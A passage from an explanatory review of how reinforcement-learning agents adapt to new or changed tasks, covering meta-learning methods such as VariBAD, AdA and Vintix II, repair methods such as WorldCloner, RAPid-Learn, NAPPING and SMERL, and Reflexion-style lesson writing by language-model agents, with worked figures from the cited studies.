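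Posterior sampling, a simpler method, needed six attempts. It picks one possible goal at random, goes there as if that goal were certain, and then picks another, so it often crosses cells it has already checked. PEARL, which Kate Rakelly and colleagues published in 2019, works similarly. In Zintgraf and colleagues' tests with simulated runners, PEARL began to do well only in the third episode, while VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first.

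The encoder's estimate of the task can depend too much on how a particular policy behaves. To reduce this dependence, *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Soufi Enavati, 2025) infers the task from states and rewards, without the agent's actions. Agents trained this way adapted faster than those trained with comparable methods on a set of simulated robot-arm tasks.

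### Learning to learn from recorded experience

The outer loops of RL² and VariBAD require the agent to interact with its environment during training. In-context reinforcement learning often uses recorded interactions instead. It trains a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to choose actions based on the experience in its input. After training, the agent improves as more experience is added to this input, with no change to its weights.

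Michael Laskin and colleagues introduced algorithm distillation in 2022. They recorded ordinary reinforcement learning agents from their clumsy first episodes to their competent later ones, and trained a transformer to predict each next action from the preceding episodes. Because the recorded actions gradually get better, the transformer can predict them well only if it reproduces the improvement. On a new task, it chooses each action based on its own earlier episodes, and its actions improve in the same way.

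The decision-pretrained transformer, which Jonathan Lee and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns from examples that each contain a set of past interactions with a task, a new state, and the action an expert would take in that state. When the interactions fit several possible tasks, the transformer learns to spread its choices over the actions that would suit each one, which works like posterior sampling. This training requires a good expert for every task. *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models* (2026) presents LDM-v0, a model for many kinds of environment, which also needs such experts.

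*Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) applied the second approach to 209 tasks in ten domains, including robot hands, simulated driving and the heating of buildings. The model has 928 million parameters, and the recordings contain 710 million time steps. Earlier versions for continuous actions gave only moderate results, probably because they could not represent several distinct good actions at once. Vintix II can represent them, so it could pass an obstacle on the left or the right without averaging the two routes.

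Polubarov and colleagues held back 46 tasks for testing. The model reached between 78% and 102% of the expert's performance in four of the ten domains when its input included up to 2,500 steps of expert demonstration. In eight domains, it did about as well when it started with an empty input and had to gather its own experience as it did with demonstrations. It did worse in the other two, which involve robot arms and two-handed manipulation. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that such models are good at using information but still limited in their ability to explore to find it.

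The input also holds only about 4,000 steps, which is under seven minutes at ten decisions a second, so the agent would need separate storage to keep a lesson for an encounter next month.

### AdA and its 25 billion training tasks

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) at DeepMind tested how well the RL² approach worked with a much larger network and far more varied training. Their agent, AdA (short for Adaptive Agent), uses a transformer as its memory and acts in XLand 2.0, a simulated three-dimensional world that it sees in first person.

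Each XLand task combines a landscape, a goal and rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a single purple cube when they come close together. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to discover them by trying combinations. A wrong combination can use up an object the agent needs, but the task resets before the next attempt. Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds.

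The researchers generated a pool of 25 billion tasks and gave AdA between one and six attempts at each one it practised. Most randomly chosen tasks would have been too easy or too hard to teach it much, so an automatic curriculum kept an archive of tasks on which AdA seemed to have the most left to learn, and AdA practised on those. During the first four billion steps, AdA also learned to imitate a smaller agent the team had trained earlier.

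Each of these components mattered. Agents that practised on randomly chosen tasks did much worse, and a plain recurrent network did not adapt in this world. Without the smaller agent to imitate, a large network performed worse than a small one.

Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. Its score rose with more attempts on over 80% of them, and the gain was especially large between one attempt and two. They also designed 30 tasks by hand and compared AdA with human players on them. Both improved with practice, AdA at least as steeply as the people, especially over the first few attempts. The players reported lag in the game, which may have lowered their scores, so the rates of improvement are easier to compare than the scores.

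In one of these tasks, Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA first tried combinations of objects and sometimes reached a dead end. Once it found the right pair, it collected and combined the objects more efficiently on later attempts. After eight attempts, it did nearly as well as a version of AdA that had trained on the test tasks. In a separate experiment, an expert made the first attempt while AdA watched. AdA then did better than without the demonstration, although it could not fully reproduce what it had seen.

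As with the maze agent, the number of attempts in training limited how long AdA kept improving. It improved for up to 13 attempts, about twice the number it had trained on. Agents with a longer memory that trained on up to 24 attempts kept improving for more than half an hour of play.

AdA needed a great deal of training to learn this quickly. It makes 7.5 observations a second, so its 100 billion training steps amount to roughly 420 years of play. According to *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023), a single training run takes five weeks, which makes the method infeasible for most academic laboratories.

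### Planning routes in an unfamiliar neighbourhood

AdA repeats the same task, but an agent in the open world is more likely to face a series of related ones. A delivery robot in a new building, for example, has to reach a different room each time, and what it sees on one trip can help on the next. *Rapid Task-Solving in Novel Environments* (Ritter, Faulkner and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem.

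The researchers began with a 4×4 grid of symbols. The agent sees the symbol at its current position and the symbol it has to reach, and receives a new target each time it succeeds. Earlier agents explored the grid well but did no better than an agent that forgot everything whenever the target changed. These agents stored what they had seen but could not combine it into new routes.

Ritter and colleagues' Episodic Planning Network adds a way to do this. It stores each move as a record of where the agent was, what it did and where it ended up. To plan, the network attaches the current goal to every record and repeatedly updates each record using all the others. Each round of updates spreads information about distance to the goal further outwards, so more rounds let the network plan further ahead. The agent then looks up its position and picks an action.

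The main test used photographs from Google Street View. The agent spent 200 steps in each unfamiliar neighbourhood, which had five intersections. It had to reach a series of randomly chosen locations, each shown only as a picture. It reached 28.7 goals per visit, or about one every seven steps. The best agent with a memory but no planner reached 14.5, and an agent with neither reached 10.0. After 10 to 15 goals, the new agent took the shortest routes. It performed almost as well in neighbourhoods with nine intersections, nearly twice as many as in training.

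This is a good example of learning from situations that are comparable but not identical, since one neighbourhood offers about 380 combinations of start and goal. Ritter and colleagues describe the test area as a "held-out city", but their appendix identifies it as the south-east of Paris. The agent had trained on the other three quarters of Paris and nine other European cities, so the neighbourhoods were less unfamiliar than that term suggests. The researchers also removed the stretches of road between intersections, which made the maps much easier to explore.

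### The objection from unforeseeable change

All these agents learn quickly on tasks that resemble their training tasks. Wray and colleagues are concerned with situations that break the designers' assumptions, and those assumptions also influence which training tasks the designers choose.

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, make a broader version of this argument. They borrow a distinction from the economist Frank Knight. Risk is uncertainty to which one can attach probabilities, such as the chance that a door is locked. Knightian uncertainty concerns events that nobody has thought of and that therefore have no probability in anyone's model. Lehman and colleagues argue that the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning leaves out this second kind, through several assumptions that look harmless one at a time:

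- The world stays the same after training. If it might vary, the researcher has to specify how.
- Distant consequences hardly count. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps only 0.004% of its value, and a car that makes ten decisions a second gets there in 100 seconds.
- Episodes are separate. A robot may learn to wear out its motors for a slightly faster run, because the next run always starts with fresh ones.
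- Experience carries no date. Training mixes old and recent data, so the agent can't learn from how its own mistakes have changed over time.

Meta-learning prepares an agent for tasks it has never seen. Lehman and colleagues accept that this answers the first point in theory, but argue that in practice "the world remains closed". The usual methods assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, and the researcher still has to choose that distribution. These methods therefore still assume a fixed world, though one made up of a collection of tasks instead of a single task.

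They also describe what the best possible agent would do under these conditions. Given an ambiguous task, it takes the actions that best reveal which kind of task it is, then carries out a solution it learned in training. It never needs to work out how to solve a new kind of problem, so training doesn't directly reward that ability.

The grid search fits this description closely. The agent already knows how to search before its three attempts, and only has to find out which of 21 familiar tasks it faces. Suppose someone puts the goal diagonally next to the start, where it never was in training. The search in the table would miss it twice, although it is only two steps away. By then the agent would have ruled out every possibility it knew, and nothing in its training would have taught it what to do next.

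Zintgraf and colleagues expect two failures of this kind in VariBAD. The encoder would form a wrong belief, and the policy would be unable to act well on a belief unlike any in its training. RL² has the same weakness, because its learning procedure is itself learned in training. MAML may be less vulnerable, because its inner loop is ordinary gradient descent and can run for as many updates as necessary. But there is no reason to expect it to learn an unfamiliar task quickly.

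Lehman and colleagues contrast these methods with evolution, which produces many different organisms and keeps those that survive conditions nobody predicted. Zebra mussels, for example, spread through the North American Great Lakes after arriving in the ballast tanks of European ships. This shows that robustness to the unforeseen is possible, but evolution achieves it only through countless failures. A single robot that must survive its first mistake can't learn this way, though its developers might use a similar process in simulation. Lehman and colleagues report no experiment showing that meta-learning agents fail as predicted, and they call their sketch of the ideal agent a caricature.

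### Broad training and tests on unfamiliar tasks

Developers can make the training tasks so varied that few situations fall completely outside them. They then don't have to foresee each situation, as long as their task generator can produce its elements. XLand 2.0 can generate more than 10⁴⁰ tasks, far too many for an agent to memorise the solutions. The rules are often hidden, so the agent also has to practise experimenting, which is useful in many settings.

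AdA's results support part of this reply. Bauer and colleagues compared agents trained on a pool of 200 million tasks with agents trained on a pool of 25 billion. The larger pool led to better results on new tasks, most clearly on those where the agents did worst, and larger networks benefited more from it. The 30 handmade tasks were designed to cover a wide range of problems, and AdA improved on most of them.

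But all the handmade tasks used XLand's own objects and rules, and AdA failed at a few that people could solve. In one, Spacer Tool, the player has to use one object to move another, a skill that almost never came up in AdA's billions of training tasks. Demonstrations by people helped a lot on some tasks, but could not make up for what the training tasks had left out.

Tests on robot-arm tasks show a similar limit. In ML45, a version of the widely used Meta-World benchmark, agents train on 45 tasks, such as opening a drawer, and then face five others. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that entirely new tasks of this kind remained difficult for every method it tested, although more varied training helped. Without demonstrations, Vintix II was also weaker on ML45, though it reached 85% of the expert's score when only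 the position of the goal was new.

ML45 may be an unfair test for an agent that starts with no information. Polubarov and colleagues cite researchers who consider it unrealistic to expect an agent to adapt to its new tasks without some further hint. A person would at least be told what the task was, but an agent in the open world may have nobody to explain a new situation.

Vintix II also can't transfer to a completely new domain, because it uses separate input and output networks for each group of tasks that share the same sensors and actions. All 46 of its test tasks came from the ten domains it had trained on.

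These results suggest that broad training helps most with situations that Wray and colleagues call out of distribution, such as unusually fast driving. It helps less with the snowy road, which needs a new feature, unless the task generator happens to produce something similar. It can't help a car whose sensors cannot tell lava from rock.

An agent that relies on this training would benefit from being able to detect when it no longer applies. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest keeping VariBAD's decoder running after deployment and comparing its predictions with what happens. Large errors might indicate that the task is unlike those in training. The agent could then update its networks or plan explicitly, instead of relying on the learning strategy it acquired in training.

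## Repairing only the part that failed

An agent can use its prediction errors to detect that some of its knowledge has failed and to identify which part. It can then relearn only that part and keep the rest. Langley's proposal for radically autonomous agents already called for this kind of diagnosis and repair.

Suppose a robot makes a delivery in 20 steps, with four possible actions at each, and its usual action at the main entrance now fails because of a new lock. Searching blindly for a whole new plan would leave it with 4²⁰, or about a trillion, possible sequences of actions. If it knows that only the step at the door has failed, it has just three other actions to try.

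This saving depends on the fault being local. A new lock affects one step, but a worn wheel affects all of them. The robot also has to find the fault, which is hard when the cause comes long before the symptom. If the robot picks up the wrong key card in the mailroom, it finds out only at the door, where none of its actions will help.

Some methods repair the agent's model of the world, others repair its behaviour directly, and others switch to a behaviour the agent prepared beforehand.

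### WorldCloner and the harmless lava

A world model is an agent's internal prediction of what its actions will lead to. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) presents WorldCloner, an agent whose world model is a list of rules. Each rule gives the effect of an action in a range of states. For example, a rule might say that if the agent is holding the yellow key at a locked door, the action "unlock" will unlock the door.

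While WorldCloner is learning, it compares the result of each action with its rules:

- If a rule covers the state and predicted the effect, WorldCloner changes nothing.
- If a rule has the right action and effect but doesn't cover the state, WorldCloner widens the rule's range.
- If a rule covers the state but predicted a different effect, WorldCloner splits the rule so that it no longer covers that state, and records the new effect in another rule.
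- If no rule fits, WorldCloner writes one for exactly that state.

Each of these repairs needs only one observation. But a neural network, rather than the rules, chooses the actions, and it has to learn from experience in the usual way.

Once the agent performs well, WorldCloner turns learning off. It turns learning back on when the same rule fails twice in a row, or when its predictions fail on more than two consecutive visits to the same state.

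In one test, the agent walks through a maze of eight by eight squares to a goal. The shortest route crosses lava, which destroys the agent, so it learns to go the long way round. Then the researchers make the lava harmless. The agent adapts as follows:

1. It keeps taking the long route. All the rules it uses there are still correct, so it notices nothing.
2. Its choices are slightly random, so it eventually steps onto the lava and survives.
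3. When the rule about lava has failed twice in a row, WorldCloner resumes learning and corrects the rule.
4. The agent practises in imagination, using the corrected rules to simulate moves across the lava. It trains its network on a mixture of 60% real and 40% imagined experience.
5. The shorter route earns more reward, so the network gradually comes to prefer it.

Balloch and colleagues compared WorldCloner with two other agents. One uses proximal policy optimization (PPO) without a world model. The other, DreamerV2, learns a neural world model and trains its policy entirely on imagined experience. The table shows how many steps each agent took to reach 95% of its final performance after each of three changes. The numbers in brackets are the minimum number of episodes, since an episode lasts at most 640 steps.

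| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava becomes harmless | 139,000 (220) | Never adapted | 83,000 (130) |
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 (3,500) | 530,000 (830) | 980,000 (1,500) |
| Harmless lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 (3,300) | 1,050,000 (1,600) | 1,070,000 (1,700) |

The true number of encounters is probably much higher. An agent that reaches the goal in t steps earns a reward of 1 − t/640, so WorldCloner, which scored 0.972 before the lava became harmless, was taking about 18 steps per trip. The long route still worked afterwards, so WorldCloner's 83,000 steps probably amount to around 4,600 trips through the maze. Both WorldCloner and PPO took more than 25,000 steps, or about 1,400 trips, to react at all.

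WorldCloner can correct a rule after one observation, but its network needs thousands of trips before the agent acts on the correction. Balloch and colleagues' description of it as adapting "in a single-shot fashion" is therefore true only of its rules. An agent that searched the corrected rules for a route could use the new information immediately, but the researchers did not test one.

DreamerV2 never learned that the lava was safe, even after 2.5 million steps. Its model predicted that lava was deadly, so its policy avoided lava and never collected data that could correct the model.

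More exploration can help with this. Balloch's doctoral dissertation, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2024), compared eleven exploration algorithms on a similar change. Only some found the safe route across the lava. But lava usually stays deadly, so an agent that occasionally steps onto it to check will usually die.

Balloch reports that DreamerV2 adapted to the key change before WorldCloner did, and the table shows that it needed only about 54% as many steps. However, it updated its policy 382 million times, compared with 1.6 million for WorldCloner. The extra updates are a serious problem for a robot with a small computer, but they don't require more encounters. When harmless lava became deadly, the two agents were almost level.

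These results are averages of only three runs. After the key change and after lava became deadly, results varied widely between runs. In some runs, DreamerV2 and WorldCloner found the new solution very early but didn't stick to it.

WorldCloner also has an easier task than most robots would have. It receives the type, colour and position of each object, and its grid worlds are deterministic, so one observation is enough to establish a rule. In a world with randomness, a rule can fail twice in a row by chance. Writing rules for a richer world is harder, although language models can now write world models as program code.

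### Adjusting a model within a few time steps

*Robots that learn to adapt* (Nagabandi and Clavera, 2019) describes a method that repairs a world model much faster and uses it immediately. A neural network predicts the result of each of the robot's movements, and a planner uses these predictions to choose the next movement. If the robot starts to slide on a slope, the predictions become wrong. The robot then adjusts the network using the last few time steps, and the planner uses the corrected predictions.

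An ordinary network would need far more data for a useful correction. The researchers therefore prepare the network with a version of MAML, the method that searches for starting weights from which learning is fast. They take a stretch of M + K consecutive time steps from the training data. The network adjusts its weights θ using the first M steps:

θ → θ′

They then measure how well θ′ predicts the next K steps, and change θ to improve that score.

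The MAML agents that adapted a policy needed 40 to 120 episodes. This robot can adapt within milliseconds because it gets more informative feedback. At every time step, it can see how its predictions differed from the actual movement, whereas a reward only scores what it did.

The researchers trained a small six-legged robot on various terrains, then tested it with a missing leg, on slippery slopes, with a load to pull, and with errors in its position estimate. It drifted less with the missing leg and avoided sliding sideways down the slopes. It clearly outperformed both a robot that did not adapt and one that adapted from ordinary starting weights. Nagabandi and Clavera note that the new conditions were similar enough to the training for the robot's prior knowledge to be useful.

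The robot adapts in less than one encounter, but it always starts from the same weights θ, so, as Nagabandi and Clavera point out, it will perform no better after many encounters with a setting than it did the first time. In the cost model, g is small but r equals 1. The method is therefore a good way to meet Wray and colleagues' requirement to persevere at the first encounter, but it doesn't meet requirement 8.

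Saving the adjusted weights could fix this if the robot could recognize when to use them again. Nagabandi and Clavera mention follow-up work on improving over time without forgetting older skills. SPIRE, the 2026 controller with six memory slots, also retains what it learned about earlier situations.

### Learning the step that is missing from a plan

Another approach is to leave most of the agent's behaviour to a planner and have the agent learn only what the planner can't do. *RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) tests this approach in a crafting game inspired by Minecraft. In a walled arena of 12 by 12 squares, the agent has to break trees, turn the logs into planks and sticks, extract rubber, and make a pogo stick.

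The planner has a description of what each action requires and what it should achieve. In one test, the game changes so that the agent can break a tree only while holding an axe, which is lying somewhere in the arena. The agent swings at a tree as usual, but the expected log doesn't appear, which shows that this step has failed.

It then uses reinforcement learning to find a replacement for that step. In each practice episode, it follows the plan up to the failed step and then explores. It loses 1 point per action and gains 1,000 when it reaches a state from which the planner can finish the task. If it achieves the step's intended effect but uses up materials it needs later, it loses 350 points.

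The agent can also direct its exploration by favouring the action that failed and any new actions, and sometimes by starting with a walk to a new object. This helps a great deal if the problem involves the new object, as it usually did in these tests. The game also identifies new objects and actions for the agent, which rarely happens in the real world.

With the axe, three versions of RAPid-Learn adapted in 1,300 to 2,350 steps. Two methods that reused the agent's old network and continued training it took 98,000 and 557,000 steps. A harder change required the agent to place a tap next to a new kind of tree. The best version of RAPid-Learn adapted in 28,500 steps and then succeeded 95% of the time, while neither of the other two methods found a reliable solution.

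Even the fastest of these results, at 1,300 steps, took roughly 100 encounters, because the agent counted as having adapted only after about 96 successes in 100 episodes. It probably found the axe long before the last of those episodes, since nearly all of them were successes. An episode lasts at most 300 steps, so the 28,500 steps for the tap took at least 95 episodes, and probably more.

RAPid-Learn is well suited to situations that recur because it stores each replacement along with the step it replaces. At the next encounter, it tries the original step and, if that fails, uses the replacement with no further learning. If trees later become breakable by hand again, the original step works and the agent doesn't use the replacement. Trying the original step first is harmless when that step is a swing at a tree, but not when its failure could damage the robot.

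In *Learning to Bridge the Gap*, Li, Kumar and colleagues (2024) let the agent decide when to return to the planner. In their simplest test, a robot has to move along a row of squares and turn on a light, but its planner has no information about the doors in the way. When the robot gets stuck, it starts learning a "bridge policy", which can call the planner as one of its actions. The planner then makes a new plan, which the robot follows until it reaches the goal or gets stuck again.

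The robot receives a reward of 1 only when it completes the whole task, with a discount factor of 0.8. Suppose opening the door takes two actions, and reaching the light and switching it on takes ten more. If the robot opens the door and then calls the planner, the call counts as a single action and the discounted reward is 0.8², or 0.64. If it does everything without the planner, the reward comes with the twelfth action and is worth 0.8¹¹, or about 0.09, so the robot learns to do only the part of the task that the planner can't.

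In two of three simulated domains, this method's performance levelled off after about 150 practice runs of 100 steps each. If each run is one encounter, that is about 150 encounters and 15,000 steps. The robot may try to open the same door many times in a single run, so it gets more practice than one attempt per encounter.

What the robot learned also carried over to harder tasks. The researchers tested it on longer rows with two to four doors, and in buildings with up to 25 rooms. The robot used the bridge policy at each door and the planner in between. Without the option to call the planner, it got stuck after passing the first obstacle. Requirement 8 describes this kind of transfer, to situations that are comparable but not identical.

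It worked partly because the bridge policy looked only at the object nearest to the robot when it got stuck, and so treated every door alike. This would fail if the cause were farther away, such as a switch across the room. The robot also learns a single bridge policy for everything that goes wrong, which Li and colleagues say would not work with several different kinds of novelty. They did not compare their method directly with RAPid-Learn. They note that giving a single reward at the end of a task might slow learning in complex settings.

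### Making exceptions to an existing policy

Many trained agents have no planner, only a neural network that maps states to actions. In *Rapid Open-World Adaptation by Adaptation Principles Learning*, Xue, Nikonova and colleagues (2023) present a method called NAPPING that leaves such a network unchanged and adds exceptions to its choices. Each exception replaces one action the network would have chosen with another in situations of a certain kind.

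Suppose the delivery robot's network can choose to push a door, swipe a card or call the front desk. It pushes the door at a newly locked entrance, and nothing happens. NAPPING then works as follows:

1. It scores each action by its immediate result. Pushing the door falls below a threshold that the designers have set.
2. It creates an exception that covers every situation in which the network would push.
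3. When one of these situations comes up, the robot tries another action, such as swiping the card. NAPPING rules out actions that score badly and keeps those that score well.
4. If swiping later fails at a different door, NAPPING creates a second exception around that failure. Each situation now belongs to whichever of the two stored failures it more closely resembles.

NAPPING measures this resemblance using the network's internal description of each situation, much as neural episodic control does when it looks up old cases. This works well if the network learned descriptions that remain useful after the change.

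Xue and colleagues tested the method in four simulated domains, with 40 episodes after each change. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The researchers changed gravity, the length of the pole and other properties to between a tenth and ten times their normal values. The best version of NAPPING brought the median score back to the maximum of 200 in under ten episodes. Agents that continued to train their networks showed no sign of adapting.

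In MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, performance jumped in the first episode with NAPPING active. That was about the sixth encounter, because the detector needed five episodes to establish that something had changed. With NAPPING, one agent failed on 59% fewer tasks and another on 71% fewer.

The other two domains were harder. In a game about crossing a busy road, NAPPING had a perfect record before the changes but recovered to a success rate of only about 50%. In Angry Birds, where the player uses a slingshot to destroy pigs behind barriers, its pass rate fell from above 90% to below 40%, then recovered to about 80% within 40 episodes. In this case the researchers told the agent when the game had changed.

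The number of actions helps explain the difference. CartPole has only two, left and right, so each exception has one alternative. In Angry Birds, the agent chooses a target, one of two trajectories and one of seven offsets. With ten possible targets, there are 140 combinations. The agent also gets far more chances to try actions in CartPole, where an episode has up to 200 actions, each with its own score.

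NAPPING therefore adapts within a handful of encounters in simple domains, but it depends on a score that the designers define for each domain. In Angry Birds, the score is the number of pigs an action destroys. The only change NAPPING failed to recover from added a bone that the player also had to destroy. A score based on immediate results can also reward an action that causes problems later.

It is unclear how well NAPPING would handle a situation that comes and goes, because each change in the tests was permanent. An exception replaces the original action, so if the old lock returned, the robot would keep swiping its card until swiping failed badly enough to trigger another repair. RAPid-Learn would instead try the original action first.

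### Choosing from behaviours prepared beforehand

An agent can avoid learning during the encounter by preparing several ways to do the same task and picking one that still works. In 2015, Antoine Cully and colleagues used this approach for a six-legged robot with damaged legs. Before deployment, a simulation of the undamaged robot produces a large map of gaits, arranged by how much each leg is used, and predicts each gait's speed. When the robot is damaged, it tries the gait with the highest predicted speed, measures the result, and updates its predictions for that gait and similar ones. It repeats this until it finds a gait nearly as fast as the best remaining prediction.

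Suppose the map predicts 30 centimetres a second for gaits that rely on the broken leg and 25 for gaits that hardly use it. The robot tries a gait from the first group and reaches only 5. It lowers its predictions for the whole group, so it next tries a gait from the second. A single trial can therefore rule out hundreds of gaits, just as one visit to a door could rule out half of the locking schedules. Nagabandi and Clavera say that methods of this kind adapt after a handful of trials.

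Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, use a much smaller selection. Their method, called SMERL, trains one network to solve a task in several ways, with a number z that determines which solution it uses. A second network watches the agent and guesses z from the states it visits. The agent receives the usual reward plus a bonus:

bonus = α × [log q(z | s) − log p(z)]

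Here q(z | s) is the probability the second network assigns to the correct solution in state s, p(z) is the probability of guessing it by chance, and α sets the size of the bonus. With five solutions, p(z) is 0.2. If the second network always identifies the right one, the part in brackets is log 5, or about 1.6. If it can only guess, that part is 0, so the agent gets a larger bonus by making the solutions easier to tell apart. But it receives the bonus only while a solution scores nearly as well as the best known one, which keeps it from learning different but useless solutions.

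When the world changes, the agent tries each of the five solutions for one episode and keeps the best. Kumar and colleagues tested this on three simulated robots by adding obstacles, pushing on a joint or disabling some motors. The table shows how each solution scored when a running robot was pushed. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Force of the push | Solution 1 | Solution 2 | Solution 3 | Solution 4 | Solution 5 |
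|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | −72 |
| 300 | −223 | −357 | −398 | −1,239 | −424 |
| 500 | −869 | −528 | −284 | −1,196 | −670 |
| 900 | −1,249 | −1,238 | −1,425 | −1,264 | −1,283 |

Solution 5 is best when nothing disturbs the robot, but solution 1 is better with a force of 300 and solution 3 with a force of 500. At 900, no solution works well.

The cost model shows when it is worth trying all five solutions. Suppose every push has a force of 300 and the scores in the table are exact. Staying with solution 5 loses about 201 points per encounter compared with solution 1, or 1,007 over five encounters. Trying each solution once loses about 1,527 over the same five encounters, mostly because of solution 4. The robot can then use solution 1 and recover the 520-point difference within three more encounters, so trying all five gives a higher total score from the eighth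 encounter onwards. If solution 4's poor score meant a broken robot, though, that solution would not be worth trying.

Five encounters is a small number, and SMERL was at least as robust in every test as the same learning algorithm without the bonus. But it can only choose among the solutions it learned in training. Kumar and colleagues' theoretical guarantee covers changes for which the best response was already a nearly optimal solution in training. A second entrance that takes 20 seconds longer would qualify, but hopping on three legs would not, because it is a poor way for an undamaged robot to move and training would not preserve it. With large disturbances, all the methods failed most of the tests.

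SMERL, NAPPING (in its simpler domains) and the robot from Cully and colleagues all improve within about ten encounters and can keep using what they find. They are fast because each chooses from a limited set of options and gets clear feedback on its choice. WorldCloner, RAPid-Learn and the bridge policy also narrow the problem, but they then train a neural network to solve it by trial and error, which took between about a hundred and several thousand encounters in the published tests.

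### Succeeding once without preparing for next time

Single-life reinforcement learning has a different goal, because the agent only has to succeed once. *You Only Live Once* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rescue robot that has to retrieve an object from a collapsed building. The robot knows the building from before the collapse, and nobody can reset it if it gets stuck.

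QWALE guides the robot back towards familiar states that previously led to success. It trains a network to estimate the probability q that a state comes from the robot's earlier experience rather than the current attempt. The training gives more weight to earlier states with higher expected reward. The robot then receives an extra reward of −log(1 − q), which is about 0.1 when q = 0.1 and about 2.3 when q = 0.9.

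Chen and colleagues tested QWALE on four simulated tasks, including moving a mug from an unfamiliar position and running over hurdles that were absent in training. The agent had up to 200,000 steps in each run. QWALE succeeded in eight to ten of ten runs on each task, while an agent that continued its earlier training succeeded in one to seven. With each failure counted as 200,000 steps, QWALE averaged 44,000 to 80,000 steps, depending on the task.

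This is by definition a single encounter, but a very long one. At ten decisions a second, 44,000 steps take about 73 minutes and 80,000 take more than two hours. The car that spends half a minute behind a towed pickup has 300 steps. The method also assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake, so the agent can try things that would be unacceptable under Wray and colleagues' first two requirements.

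Chen and colleagues end the trial as soon as the agent completes the task. Its networks have changed by then, which might help if the same situation came up again, but the researchers did not test a second attempt.

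## Reviewing an encounter afterwards and recording the lesson

An agent may have only seconds to respond during an encounter, but it often has hours afterwards to work out what went wrong and what to try when the situation returns. Wray and colleagues' proposal relies on such a review to meet requirement 8.

### Appraisal, metareasoning and reflection

The proposal starts with appraisal, a set of quick judgements about how a situation affects the agent: how new it is, how urgent, whether it helps or hinders the agent's goals, and how much control the agent has. The idea comes from psychology, where appraisal theories explain emotions as combinations of such judgements. Someone who faces an unexpected event beyond their control may feel relief if it suits their goals and fear if it doesn't. Wray and colleagues want the judgements for their practical use, not to give agents emotions. The same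 judgements apply to a locked door and a snowy road, so an agent can try to make them even when it knows little else about the situation.

The agent then uses its appraisals for metareasoning, or deciding how to decide. Suppose the delivery robot finds a door locked. If the parcel is due in two minutes, the robot should follow a quick rule, such as calling the front desk. When no delivery is urgent, it has time to search for another entrance. One of Wray and colleagues' objections to existing methods was that a preset time limit on planning ignores this difference.

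So far this helps only with the encounter in progress. Wray and colleagues add that metareasoning can also trigger reflection, an analysis of the response after the event. The agent would learn from it offline and be better prepared for similar situations. They describe this step in one sentence in a table, and don't explain how the agent would find the cause of a failure or what it would store. The whole approach is an untested hypothesis. One of their open questions is how to match appraisals to ways of deciding, which the agent would also have to learn.

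### Reflexion and the mug under the lamp

Other researchers have built and tested the review step by itself, using agents based on large language models. The model's weights stay the same, and the agent improves by reading lessons that it wrote earlier. The harness, which is the software around the model, manages the process:

1. The agent attempts a task.
2. A rule, a test or a language model judges the outcome.
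3. A language model reads the record of the attempt and writes a lesson.
4. The harness stores the lesson.
5. At the next suitable task, the harness adds the lesson to the model's input.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential version of this loop and tested it on 134 household tasks from ALFWorld. A simple rule ended an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. The agent then wrote a lesson and restarted the task with its last three lessons included in its input.

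In one task, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It searched the drawers and then went to desk 1, where it saw both a mug and a lamp. It picked up the mug, but then went looking for a lamp as if it had not seen one. It walked to desk 2 and tried twice to switch on the lamp from there, but nothing happened and the attempt failed.

The agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, that the lamp was on desk 1, and that it would go there first next time. Its second attempt took only three actions. It went to desk 1, picked up the mug and switched on the lamp.

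The lesson worked even though part of the diagnosis was wrong. The agent had failed because it walked away from the lamp, not because it took the mug first, which it did again on the second attempt. The useful part of the lesson was the lamp's location, which helps only in that room. A lesson for other rooms would be to check what the agent has already seen before searching, and to use a lamp where it stands.

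An agent that wrote lessons between attempts completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds. An agent that retried without writing lessons stopped improving after six or seven rounds and finished about 22 percentage points lower. On a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, written lessons improved accuracy by 8 points more than only showing the model its previous attempt.

Judging the attempt matters as much as writing down the lesson. GPT-4 solved 60% of 50 hard programming problems without testing or reflection, and 68% when it tested its programs and reflected on the failures. Its score stayed at 60% when it tested without reflecting, and fell to 52% when it reflected without testing, because it couldn't identify which programs were already correct and made harmful changes to them.

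Reflexion also failed to improve an agent that shopped on a simulated website. Shinn and colleagues stopped the test after four rounds because the agent was not writing helpful lessons. They concluded that the method could not solve tasks that require very varied exploration. Reflexion did not improve a small model's performance on programming problems either.

### Lessons for similar tasks

An agent in Reflexion retries the same task immediately. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested whether lessons from one task help with others. Their agent attempted a series of tasks once each, most of them on simulated websites. After each task, a language model judged whether the agent had succeeded and wrote at most three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. The model was instructed not to mention specific websites or search terms.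 For each new task, the harness retrieved the lessons from the most similar earlier task.

For example, a customer might ask when they made their first purchase. An agent without lessons looked at a list of recent orders and gave the date of the latest one. An agent with a relevant lesson opened the full order history and found the right date.

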